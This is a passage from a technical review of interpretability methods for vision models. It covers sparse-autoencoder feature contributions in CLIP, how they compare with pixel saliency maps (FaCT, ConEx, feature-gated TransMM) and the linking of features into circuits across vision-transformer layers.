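These tests mainly show that the straight-line approximation is good enough for ranking. The score estimates what happens when a feature drops to zero, and the tests set features to zero, so it should do well on them. Comparing it with a ranking by exact ablation would have shown how much worse the approximate ranking is. The tests also cover a narrow range of images, because Dreyer and colleagues used the first 100 ImageNet classes, which in the usual order are all animals. The scores might rank features less well for kitchens or street scenes, where a class name describes only part of the image.

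### Do the important features make sense?

A ranking helps only if people can tell what the top features stand for. Dreyer and colleagues label each feature automatically. They use a smaller CLIP-style model to compute image vectors for the photographs that activate the feature most. They then average these vectors and choose the class name whose text vector is closest to the average. They subtract the average's similarity to an empty text, so a label has to fit better than no label.

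Some strongly active features, such as those for clip art, computer game renderings, and US states, fit none of the roughly 21,000 class names tested. A feature that contributes a lot to the prediction but matches every expected label poorly is worth inspecting by hand, because the model may be relying on something its users haven't thought of.

The "clarity" score measures how interpretable a feature is, and is high when the photographs that activate the feature most strongly look alike. Of the 30,000 features for ViT-L/14, 17,455 fired often enough to be scored, and most of those had low clarity. But features that fired more strongly on their top 20 images tended to have higher clarity (correlation 0.75).

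Dreyer and colleagues go further and infer that highly *relevant* features tend to be more interpretable, because activation is one factor in the contribution score. But activation ranked features poorly in their own tests, so this is weaker support than a direct correlation between contribution and clarity would be. The clarity score also favours features whose examples look similar, so the feature for "three" described earlier would probably score low even though people can understand it.

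### Finding predictions that rely on the wrong feature

Contribution scores can also reveal when CLIP matches an image to a caption for the wrong reason. Dreyer and colleagues searched for such cases in CLIP ViT-B/16 with a fifth of ImageNet's training images:

1. For each class, compute every feature's contribution to the similarity between the class name and about 200 images of that class. Record the mean and standard deviation.
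2. Find images of *other* classes that nevertheless have a high similarity to the class name.
3. On those images, flag any feature whose contribution is more than three standard deviations above its mean for the class.
4. Look through the flagged features by hand.

When the label "crane" means the bird, a feature for construction machinery should contribute almost nothing to the prediction on photographs of the bird. If the feature contributes a lot on a picture of a building site, CLIP has matched the label to the machine.

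The threshold of three standard deviations is less strict than it sounds, because most sparse features are zero on most images and so their contributions don't follow a bell curve. If a feature fires on only 2 of 200 class images and contributes 0.01 each time, its mean contribution is 0.0001 and its standard deviation is about 0.001. The next time it contributes 0.01, that value is about ten standard deviations above the mean, even though it is normal for this feature when it fires. The manual check is therefore an essential part of the method.

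The search found over 220 failure cases of four types. The researchers then tested whether better text could help. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random image of the correct class scores higher than a random misleading one. The table shows how much the AUC changed when they put the class name into phrases such as "an image of a crane", and when they used ImageNet's longer class names. The ± values are standard errors.

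| Type of failure | Cases | Change in AUC with phrases | Change in AUC with longer names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings ("crane") | 76 | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns ("Egyptian cat") | 78 | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 |
| Written words in the image | 21 | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 |

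Longer names clearly helped with ambiguous words and compound nouns, which suggests that much of the problem there comes from the text rather than from what CLIP detects in the image. The gains for written words are less certain, at about two standard errors. Longer names didn't help at all with spurious correlations, where CLIP relies on something that tends to accompany the object.

Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors handled ambiguous words better, as expected since they don't use the class name, but were more susceptible to spurious correlations. The features that drive a prediction therefore depend partly on how the output is computed, even when the image vector is the same. Larger CLIP models generally did better but still had all four kinds of failure.

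### Features with no place in the image

Dreyer and colleagues attribute predictions only to class-token features after the last block. Their contribution scores can therefore show that a stethoscope feature raised the similarity to "doctor", but not which part of the image was responsible. The scores also leave out how earlier layers produced the feature, as the researchers acknowledge.

An effective receptive field could supply the location. So could the gradient step in *From Activation to Intervention*, which uses a second SAE to find supporting patch features one layer earlier. The score is again activation times gradient, but the output to be explained is now the activation of the class-token feature. If $z_{p,k}$ is the activation of patch feature $k$ at patch $p$, $w_k$ its direction, and $g_p$ the gradient of the class-token feature with respect to that patch's token, the score is

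$$\sigma_k = \sum_{p} \big|\, z_{p,k}\; g_p^{\top} w_k \,\big|$$

The sum covers the smallest set of patches that together have at least 80% of the total gradient length. Because of the absolute values, a patch feature that suppresses the class-token feature can also have a high score.

In a test on DINOv3 with photographs of birds, the top patch feature for one class-token feature was an "Elsewhere" feature. Other high-ranking patch features tracked properties such as colour and shape. The method changed the class-token feature more selectively than the raw gradient did only when it combined more than 32 patch features, and the effect levelled off at around 128. A single class-token feature may therefore depend on dozens of patch features, but an SAE that splits one visual property into many similar features would give the same impression.

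For SAEs trained on patch tokens, each feature has a contribution at every patch. Summing the contributions of all features at each patch gives a heatmap that researchers can compare with pixel saliency maps.

### Learning a dictionary of contributions

All these methods train an SAE on activations first and measure contributions afterwards. The SAE may therefore spend much of its dictionary on things the model represents but doesn't use for the prediction. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, reverse the order. Their method, CODEC, has three main steps:

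1. Use Integrated Gradients to compute how much each hidden neuron contributes to the model's highest logit, at every position in the image.
2. Add up the contributions over all positions, so that each channel (the same neuron at every position) has one number per image.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these lists of contributions from a few "modes".

A mode is a group of channels that tend to contribute to the output together. A channel that fires strongly on an image but has no effect on the logit adds nothing to the data, so there is nothing for the autoencoder to represent. The modes use only positive contributions, so they also leave out anything that lowers the logit, like feature 2 in the worked example.

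CODEC's main experiments used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In each image, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Modes learned from contributions also matched ImageNet classes more closely than modes learned from activations, particularly in the middle layers.

However, part of that match is built into the method. It computes contributions to the highest logit, so the gradient depends on which class the model predicted. A channel can have identical activations on two images but contribute differently because the model assigned the images to different classes. Melander and colleagues point out that the autoencoder never receives the class labels but does receive information about the predicted class indirectly.

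Their ablation results are stronger evidence. For the class "black widow", they took the two modes that matched it best and switched off the 2% of channels with the most weight in those modes. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, they needed to switch off fewer channels to disable the target class when they chose channels by contribution modes instead of activation modes.

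Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to small convolutional networks that predict how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes, and to a Base-size vision transformer. In the transformer, contributions were again sparser than activations, and contribution modes again worked better for ablation than activation modes. But ablation was less effective than in the convolutional networks. The researchers treated tokens as positions in the image and summed contributions across them, and they suggest that transformers may need a different way of combining tokens. One problem could be that the sum includes the class token, which has no position, along with the patches.

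Unlike a CODEC mode, an ordinary SAE feature has a direction in the model's activations, so researchers can remove it, strengthen it or trace it to other outputs. A CODEC mode describes the channels' effects on one chosen output. With a different output, such as the second-highest logit, the contributions would change, and the modes might no longer fit them.

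## Do feature attributions agree with pixel saliency maps?

At a single layer, feature attributions and gradient-based saliency usually have to agree closely. The contributions of all the features at a patch add up to nearly the value an ordinary gradient method gives that patch, and the difference comes from what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Pixel saliency maps can still look quite different, because attention has mixed information across patches by that layer and because saliency methods often disagree with each other. None of the studies discussed here reports an overlap or a rank correlation between SAE-based maps and pixel maps, so it is unclear how different they usually look.

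### What agreement could mean

A single feature's map needn't resemble the saliency map, as in the kingfisher example, so a fair comparison uses the sum of all the features' contributions.

Agreement between the maps can mean several things. They might highlight the same location, which researchers could measure by taking the top patches of each map and dividing the number of shared patches by the number that appear in either. They might rank all the patches in the same order, which Spearman's rank correlation measures (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders). Or deleting patches in the order of one map might lower the output as fast as deleting them in the order of the other.

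A pair of maps can pass one of these tests and fail another. If two maps of a 14 × 14 grid are identical except that the five highest-ranked patches have swapped places with the next five, their rank correlation is 0.9998 because the other 186 patches match, but their top fives have no patch in common. Similarly, a photograph might contain two stop signs, either of which is enough for the model to recognise the class. If one map ranks the left sign first and the other ranks the right, their top patches don't overlap, but their deletion curves could be the same.

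An agreement score also needs a baseline. Since most subjects are near the middle of the frame, the saliency maps of two unrelated photographs may overlap a lot. Comparing each feature map with the saliency map of a different photograph would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

### Why the sums nearly match

The supplement to *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, a 2026 workshop paper, gives the algebra. Take one patch at one layer, with activation $x$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $x$. The output's slope in feature $i$'s activation $a_i$ is $g^\top v_i$, where $v_i$ is the feature's direction, so the usual contribution estimate is $a_i\, g^\top v_i$. Adding up all the features gives

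$$s = \sum_i a_i\, g^\top v_i = g^\top \sum_i a_i v_i = g^\top \hat{x}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction without its constant term. A saliency method with no SAE can multiply the same gradient by the real activation:

$$g^\top x = s + g^\top e, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

The two scores differ only by the gradient times the error $e$, which here includes the constant. The SAEs in the supplement normalise each activation before encoding it, so the equation is exact only after we undo the normalisation.

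Those SAEs explain between 90.6% and 99.1% of the variance, depending on the dataset and layer. The scores can still differ by more than a few per cent, because variance is a squared quantity. An SAE that explains 98% of the variance leaves an error whose typical length is about 14% of the activation's typical distance from its mean. The error also affects the score more if it points along the gradient. Suppose the activation is (10, 1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (10, 0), which loses only about 1% of the squared length. If the gradient is (0, 1), the method without an SAE gives the patch a score of 1, while the SAE's features have a total contribution of 0.

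Such an extreme case is probably rare, but SAE training doesn't prevent it, because the loss doesn't depend on the gradient. The supplement attributes the gap to gradients in directions "orthogonal to learned SAE features", which is a little misleading, because 49,152 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space leave few directions, if any, that are perpendicular to all of them. The error is better understood as what the *active* features failed to reconstruct on this patch.

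### What can still separate the maps

The equation compares scores for patch tokens at one layer, whereas a pixel saliency map traces scores back to the image. In the kingfisher example, the bill feature contributed −0.03 at the water token. Distributing that contribution according to the shares in the feature's effective receptive field would put −0.018 on the bill, −0.0075 on the head, −0.003 on the water and −0.0015 on the branch. The same computation therefore appears as a slightly negative patch of water in the feature map and a slightly dimmer bill in the pixel map.

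Agreement also depends on the saliency method. TransMM, an alternative to gradient times activation, discards negative values, while the sum of feature contributions keeps them. Differences between TransMM maps and feature contributions therefore partly reflect how each method handles evidence against the class.

Then there is cancellation. Suppose a model's output is its score for "tiger", and two patches have these contributions:

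| Patch | Feature contributions | Heatmap score | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur behind cage bars | striped fur +0.5, metal bars −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Grass | tall grass +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A heatmap gives both patches the same colour. If the contributions are accurate, this correctly reflects the effect of removing either whole patch, which would lower the score by about 0.1. But the heatmap doesn't show the strongest evidence in the picture, or that the bars count against "tiger".

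The equation above still holds when contributions cancel, because the SAE-based heatmap adds up the same numbers and also shows 0.1. But researchers often present SAE results as a list of the most important features, and cancellation can make either kind of heatmap disagree with that list. Someone using the list would look at the caged fur first, even though neither heatmap gives a reason to prefer it to the grass.

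### Using features to correct a saliency map

Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used feature contributions to adjust TransMM. At a few chosen layers, the method works as follows:

1. Add up the contributions of all the features at each patch $t$ to get its score $s_t$.
2. Subtract the median score of the image's patches, and divide by a measure of how far scores typically lie from the median. Call the result $\hat{s}_t$.
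3. Turn this into a multiplier, called a gate: $w_t = c^{\tanh(\kappa \hat{s}_t)}$.
4. Multiply patch $t$'s column in TransMM's matrix of gradient-weighted attention by $w_t$, then carry on with TransMM as usual.

The constant $c$ sets the largest possible gate, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the gates approach it. With $c = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a patch at the median has a gate of 1, so its column is unchanged. The gate multiplies a patch's column by 5.8 when $\hat{s}_t = 2$ and by 0.17 when $\hat{s}_t = -2$. Since the median is the reference point, a patch that supports the class can still get a gate below 1 if most other patches support the class more.

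Šula tested the method on chest X-rays (COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy), on endoscopy images of six landmarks in the digestive tract, and on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The medical models were Base-size vision transformers fine-tuned for each task, and the ImageNet model was a CLIP ViT-B/32. The three metrics all replace patches with the image's mean value:

- SaCo sorts the patches by saliency, splits them into equal groups and removes one group at a time. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the groups with more saliency cause larger drops in the model's confidence.
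- Faithfulness Correlation removes random sets of 20 patches and correlates the total saliency of each set with the change in the logit.
- Pixel Flipping is a deletion test, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Map | SaCo | Faithfulness Correlation | Pixel Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | with gates | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | with shuffled gates | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
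| Endoscopy | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | with gates | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | with shuffled gates | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| | with gates | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | with shuffled gates | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The gates improved SaCo by 10.5–34.8%, Faithfulness Correlation by 9.7–43.0% and Pixel Flipping by 1.8–10.8%. The smallest gain, for Pixel Flipping on endoscopy images, was not statistically significant. Šula suggests that TransMM already finds the most important patches, which have the most influence on the Pixel Flipping score, and that the gates mostly correct the patches in the middle of the ranking. If so, the old and new maps would look similar at their brightest points and differ elsewhere.

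A stronger gate can make a map more faithful by one metric and less faithful by another. In the workshop version's ImageNet tests, raising the gate's base from 2 to 20 improved SaCo from 0.340 to 0.426 but worsened Pixel Flipping from 8.149 to 8.515.

### How much of the gain comes from the dictionary?

The SAE itself may contribute little to the improvement over TransMM. TransMM uses attention weights and their gradients but doesn't directly use the residual stream's activations, so a gate based on gradient times activation might improve it without any SAE. This is the "Direct" baseline in the workshop supplement. By the equation above, its scores differ from the SAE's only through the SAE's reconstruction error. On ImageNet, the SAEs at the three layers used for gating explain at least 98% of the variance, so the two gates and the resulting maps should be similar in most images.

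The thesis's final tests compare the gates with unmodified TransMM and with a shuffled control, in which each feature keeps its activation but gets another feature's direction. The control scores lower, and Šula concludes that the gates depend on what the features mean. The final tests don't compare the gates with a Direct gate.

However, shuffling removes more than the features' meaning. The activations multiplied by the wrong directions no longer add up to anything like the patch's real activation, so the score becomes the gradient times an unrelated vector. A Direct gate uses the real activation without any features. The control therefore shows that the score has to reflect what the patch contains, but it can't show that a dictionary is the best way to do that.

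The thesis also tried gates based only on activations or only on gradients, and these generally did worse than combining the two. The gradient-only gate was a weak test because it adds up the gradients for every feature in the dictionary, including the many that aren't active on the patch. This is the same as multiplying every patch's gradient by the same vector.

The dictionary clearly adds a breakdown of each score by feature, which a Direct gate can't provide. Among the 100 ImageNet photographs whose maps improved most, Šula found a face feature that reduced the weight of the wearer's face when the class was "academic gown". Another feature reduced the weight of watermarks and other printed text. Without the features, a reader would see only that those patches had become darker.

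The breakdown also helps explain failures. A feature for feathers and animal skin was the most frequent cause of worse maps in layer 6. It lowered the weight of patches in 96% of cases, and on photographs of vultures and bald eagles it removed the bird from the map. This may be because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Slightly more feather texture might lower the score for "vulture", even though removing all of it would lower the score much further.

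### FaCT, where the parts have to add up

Another way to get agreement is to build the model so that its explanations are exact sums. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, did this with B-cos networks, which replace ordinary layers with ones that have no constant terms. If $\hat{w}$ is a weight vector of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

$$f(x) = (\hat{w}^\top x)\,\lvert\cos(\hat{w}, x)\rvert^{B-1} = \tilde{w}(x)^\top x$$

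The cosine reduces the output when the input and the weights point in different directions. For any particular image, the unit multiplies its input by a fixed set of numbers, $\tilde{w}(x)$. A stack of such layers does the same, so its output is exactly the sum of one contribution from each input value.

FaCT inserts a TopK SAE with no encoder bias between two layers of the network and passes only the reconstruction on to the later layers. The reconstruction error can't influence the output, because FaCT throws it away. Each logit is then an exact sum of feature contributions, and each feature's total activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions:

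$$\text{logit} = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \tilde{W}_{ijk}\, U_{ijk}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} U_{ijk} = \sum_{\text{pixels } p} A_{k,p}$$

$U_{ijk}$ is feature $k$'s activation at position $(i,j)$, $\tilde{W}_{ijk}$ is the weight the rest of the network applies to that activation, and $A_{k,p}$ is pixel $p$'s share of feature $k$'s activation. In one example, a feature for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". Percentages are meaningful here, unlike in CLIP, where the contributions don't add up to the score.

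Substituting the pixel shares into the logit gives an exact pixel map of each feature's contribution, and these maps add up to the pixel map of the whole logit. Feature attributions and pixel saliency therefore agree by construction in FaCT. A feature's contribution map can still differ from the map of where its activation came from, because the two have the same shape only if the later layers give the feature the same weight everywhere it fires. Suppose a wheel feature fires equally on both wheels of a bus, but the later layers give the front wheel twice the weight. The activation map then shows two equally bright wheels, while the contribution map shows the front wheel twice as bright as the rear one.

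The method lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points compared with the original B-cos networks, and it worked for both vision transformers and convolutional networks. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted features in order of contribution, the logit fell faster than when they ranked features by gradients or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance from how much the output varies when the features are randomly changed. In one layer, accuracy collapsed after they deleted only a few features, which contributed to every decision the model made.

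Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't show how the output would change if a feature were absent. For example, a B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and an input of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 between its weights and input, so its output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The exact split gives all of this to the first input and none to the second. But without the second input, the cosine would be 1 and the output would be 3. The second input lowered the output by 1.2 despite its contribution of zero, because it reduced the weight on the first input.

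FaCT also gives an example of what even an exact pixel map leaves out. The model classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball. The pixel maps for the two classes didn't explain the mistake, but the features did. Features for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits, and only a few features were specific to one sport. When the same patch of ball supports both classes, the two heatmaps can show only that it is bright in both.

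### ConEx, which multiplies concepts by saliency

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine the two kinds of map directly. Their concepts come from words, not from an SAE. A language model suggests attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds them in photographs. The direction for a concept is the average activation on segments that show it, minus the average on segments that show other concepts. The method then builds a saliency map in four steps:

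1. Map where the network's activations match the concept.
2. Multiply this, location by location, by the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns to the channels associated with the concept.
3. Blank out the region where the concept is present, and record the fraction by which the class probability falls.
4. Multiply each concept's map by that fraction, and add the maps together.

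The researchers also replaced LRP with three other saliency methods. The table shows insertion and deletion scores for a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet. IIA is related to Integrated Gradients, and SHAP is the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP.

| Saliency method | Insertion alone | Insertion with concepts | Deletion alone | Deletion with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
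| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| IIA | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |

Concepts improved all three methods, and the weakest improved most. The scores with LRP were slightly better still, at 59.21 and 8.34. However, part of the improvement probably comes from step 3, which measures the effect of removing a region. The deletion test favors maps that predict this effect, and Grad-CAM alone does not use that measurement. A fairer control would weight ordinary image segments by the same drop in probability, without concepts.

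ConEx also can't show whether concept maps and saliency maps agree, because it multiplies them. If a region matches a concept but has no relevance, or has relevance but matches no concept, the product is zero and the region disappears from the combined map. The map looks cleaner, but it hides the disagreements that someone searching for an unexpected cause would want to see. An SAE has an advantage here because its dictionary can include features that nobody thought to name beforehand.

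For now, the maps work only for convolutional networks. Elisha and colleagues say that the maps need a close link between a token's position and its content, and that vision transformers lack this link. They build concept directions for transformers, but only to measure how much a concept matters to a class overall.

### When the maps disagree, which one is wrong?

Pixel saliency has a poor record on transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saliency methods on eight image models with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each model, they ranked the methods by how often the brightest pixel in the saliency map fell inside the box around the object. The average rank correlation between two models was only 0.35, so a method that works well on one model may do badly on another.

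Landing in the box is an easy test because the boxes are large and central, so a random pixel succeeds 61% of the time. The researchers also measured the share of each map's total brightness that fell inside the object's exact outline, for which a random map scores 0.18. The table compares a convolutional network with a plain Base-size vision transformer.

| Method | Peak in box: ResNet-50 | Peak in box: ViT-B/16 | Share on object: ResNet-50 | Share on object: ViT-B/16 |
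|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradients | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights, and VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image. On the transformer, Grad-CAM++ hit the box less often than a random pixel would. No method put more than 60% of its brightness on the object in any model.

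These numbers measure location, so they don't prove that a map is unfaithful. But some maps also changed a lot when the image barely changed. On the benchmark's sensitivity score, where lower is more stable, Grad-CAM went from 0.27 on the ResNet to 1.94 on the transformer. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, was the most stable method on the transformer at 0.09. However, its peak fell inside the box only 64% of the time, barely above chance, so it may be stable because it hardly responds to the image.

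In their benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found that Faithfulness Correlation, one of Šula's three metrics, did little to separate good methods from bad ones. They removed small sets of pixels and used only 20 sets per image, whereas Šula removed 20 whole patches at a time, so the finding may not apply to Šula's results. Still, the 43% gain on this metric would be a weak reason to trust the gates if the other two metrics hadn't also improved.

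The gradient itself causes part of the problem. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025), in *LibraGrad*, attribute this to transformers lacking FullGrad-completeness, a property that convolutional networks have. A network has this property if multiplying each input and constant by its gradient and adding the results gives the output. A normalisation layer can break this because it removes the length of its input, which is also why CLIP's gradient scores cancel out. Mehri and colleagues correct the gradient by removing or rescaling some of the paths it takes backwards through the network, which does not change the model's predictions.

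SAE feature contributions use the same gradient as saliency maps, so a distorted gradient can affect both. Suppose the SAE is at layer 6 of 12. A distortion in layers 7 to 12 affects the feature contributions and gradient times activation equally, so the two would agree but could both be wrong. A distortion in layers 1 to 6 affects only the pixel saliency map. Agreement between feature contributions and the pixel map is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and disagreement is more likely to come from the early layers or from the SAE's error.

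According to *DAVE* (2026), pixel saliency maps can also contain regular artefacts because vision transformers cut the image into patches and move information between them through attention. *DAVE* proposes a method that keeps only the parts of the gradient that stay stable when the image changes slightly. A feature map that stops at the patch tokens avoids fine-grained artefacts but shows no detail smaller than a patch.

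Maps based on raw attention can fail in a different way. *LeGrad* (2025) reports that register tokens often receive a lot of attention even though the output's gradient with respect to that attention is negligible. An attention map would make such a token look important, but slightly changing the attention to it would hardly affect the output. If a map of feature contributions is dark at the same token, it is probably more accurate there than the attention map.

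Hiding parts of the image to decide between the two methods favours pixel saliency maps, because it tests the importance of pixels, whereas feature contributions belong to tokens. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that evidence for a class forms through interactions between patch tokens across layers, and that changing the input can be a poor guide to a patch's importance. They intervene on the model's internal activations instead. In the kingfisher picture, covering the water would have little effect, but replacing the water *token* in a late layer would also remove the information about the bill that attention had carried there.

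If an SAE-based map and a pixel saliency map conflict, a researcher could first compute gradient times activation at the SAE's layer and compare it with the summed feature contributions. If these differ, the cause is the reconstruction error, and the SAE-based map is the one to doubt. If they match, the conflict comes from the computation between the pixels and that layer, or from the saliency method's own rules. The comparison needs only one backward pass per image, and running it on a few thousand photographs would provide the missing rank correlations.

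## Can features be linked across layers into a circuit?

Researchers can link features across the layers of a vision transformer into a circuit, a small graph in which each edge estimates how much one feature affects another. In tests on ImageNet, such circuits recover most of the model's score for the right class. To keep the graphs readable, the best-tested method leaves out where in the image each feature fires and which attention or MLP block connects it to the next feature.

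### Why images make this harder

Researchers first studied circuits in convolutional image networks, but they developed the methods for linking SAE features by working with language models and short texts. In a sentence of ten tokens, attention can move information between 100 ordered pairs of tokens. A 224 × 224 image in a ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens and therefore 38,809 pairs. If each layer has an SAE with 3,000 features, a graph for that image with a node for each feature at each token would have 591,000 nodes per layer and about 350 billion possible edges between neighbouring layers. Most features are inactive on any one image, but even a tiny share of those edges would be too many to read.

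Researchers studying language models can choose a narrow task, such as picking the verb form that agrees with a subject, and look for the circuit that performs it. Image classifiers rarely have tasks this narrow. Averaging the circuits found for many dog photographs is a poor substitute, because the model may recognise one dog by its face and another by its fur.

Measuring every edge by ablation would take too many runs, so researchers estimate the edges from gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers.

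### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is the most complete attempt so far to link features across layers into a circuit. It also contains the hand-labelled survey of 6,600 features described earlier. The method reuses the survey's TopK SAEs, one for the residual stream at each layer of three models (a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2). Each feature is a node, and each layer also has an error node for what its SAE failed to reconstruct. The researchers chose SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

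They then pick a number to explain, $m$. For a classification, this is the logit of the target class minus the average logit of all classes, so anything that raises every class equally doesn't count. An edge from an upstream feature $u$ to a downstream feature $d$ in the next layer gets the score

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset, usually zero for a feature that rarely fires. This is attribution patching again, but for one route through the network. In the kingfisher photograph, suppose an upstream feature for thin shapes has an activation of 2.0 and a median of 0. If raising it by 1 raises the bill feature by 0.4, and raising the bill feature by 1 raises $m$ by 0.1, the edge scores 0.1 × 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.08. That is the estimated amount of $m$ that would disappear if the thin-shape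 feature stopped supplying the bill feature.

The method builds the circuit backwards from the output:

1. In the last layer, select the $k$ features that matter most to the target class.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's edges into the features already selected, and keep the $k$ features with the highest totals.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Earlier methods for language models ranked a feature by its total effect through *all* downstream features. The difference matters when a feature has a strong effect by a route outside the circuit, as in this invented example:

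| Upstream feature | Edge to bill feature (in the circuit) | Edge to river feature (not in the circuit) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin shapes | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Blurred green | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

If only one feature can be kept, the new ranking selects the thin-shapes feature, whereas the older ranking selects the blurred-green feature, which contributes little to the bill feature.

### Making it fast and less noisy

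Each feature appears only once per layer because the researchers aggregate over tokens. They average each feature's activation over the image and sum the edge scores over all pairs of an upstream token $i$ and a downstream token $j$:

$$I(u \to d) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\,\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial u_i}\,(u_i - u_i')$$

Computing this directly takes a backward pass for every downstream feature at every token. Because only the sum over downstream tokens matters, the researchers use a faster method based on a Jacobian-vector product. They first compute the slopes $c_j = \partial m/\partial d_j$ and hold them constant. They then combine the feature's activations at all tokens into one number, $\sum_j c_j d_j$, and run a single backward pass from it. This pass gives the slope for every upstream feature at every token, already summed over the downstream tokens. The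 speedup is about 200 times, roughly equal to the number of tokens, and computing a circuit takes a few seconds per image on one graphics card.

To reduce noise, the researchers use LibraGrad, the gradient correction described in the previous section, and extend it to SAEs. These SAEs divide each activation by its standard deviation before encoding and multiply by the standard deviation afterwards. The researchers block the gradient through the standard deviation because it would stop the contributions from summing to the output. Even then, the sum matches the output only if it includes a term for the network's constants, which the method leaves out of the graph.

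### Three tests of a circuit

The researchers tested circuits on 1,500 random images from ImageNet's validation set, using three measures.

**Faithfulness** tests whether the circuit is enough to produce the output. The researchers keep the circuit's features and set all others to their median values:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every feature set to its median. If $m$ is 10 for the full model, 2 for the empty circuit and 8 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%.

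**Completeness** tests whether the model needs the circuit. It is the same fraction, computed with the circuit's features removed and everything else kept. A low value means that little of the output remains, so the researchers report 1 − completeness, where higher is better.

To measure **causality** within the circuit, the researchers ablate its features in one layer and calculate the average percentage by which its features in later layers weaken.

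The table gives results for the supervised model, DINOv2 and CLIP, in that order. "Naive" circuits use the older ranking and uncorrected gradients, while "full method" circuits use the backward selection with the gradient correction.

| Circuit | Faithfulness (%) | Causality (%) | 1 − completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, random | 24.9 / 24.7 / 25.0 | – | 81.0 / 82.6 / 87.7 |
| Neurons, naive | 23.0 / 25.8 / 29.2 | – | 95.2 / 94.9 / 97.1 |
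| Neurons, full method | 61.4 / 42.8 / 32.4 | – | 94.2 / 94.4 / 95.4 |
| Features, random | 30.2 / 27.5 / 27.0 | 35.6 / 33.9 / 31.1 | 78.1 / 90.1 / 84.4 |
| Features, naive | 64.9 / 58.9 / 50.7 | 46.9 / 42.2 / 40.3 | 94.2 / 99.0 / 99.3 |
| Features, backward selection only | 74.2 / 64.1 / 52.2 | 48.6 / 43.4 / 43.0 | 93.4 / 98.8 / 99.2 |
| Features, full method | 94.1 / 85.1 / 82.3 | 54.5 / 54.8 / 53.8 | 99.6 / 99.8 / 99.7 |

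Most of the gain in faithfulness comes from the gradient correction. In CLIP, the correction adds 30.1 points, while backward selection adds 1.5. Feature circuits are also far more faithful than neuron circuits, probably in part because features are sparse. A small share of a dictionary can include most of the features active on an image, whereas nearly every neuron is active to some degree.

The completeness scores only weakly distinguish the methods, since random feature circuits already score 78–90%. Removing random features from every layer at once is probably enough to ruin the output.

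Each faithfulness score is the area under a curve over many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the dictionary to all of it, so a score of 94.1% doesn't mean that a handful of features reproduces 94.1% of the output. With 3,000 features per layer, 0.1% is three features per layer. The diagrams in the paper also use three per layer, so they are near the smallest size tested, where faithfulness is likely to be lowest. The largest size is the whole model, which is perfectly faithful however the features are ranked.

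The researchers also cap faithfulness at 100%. A circuit can exceed 100% if it leaves out evidence against the class. The cap gives such a circuit a perfect score even though its output differs from the model's, and a circuit at 130% is arguably as wrong as one at 70%.

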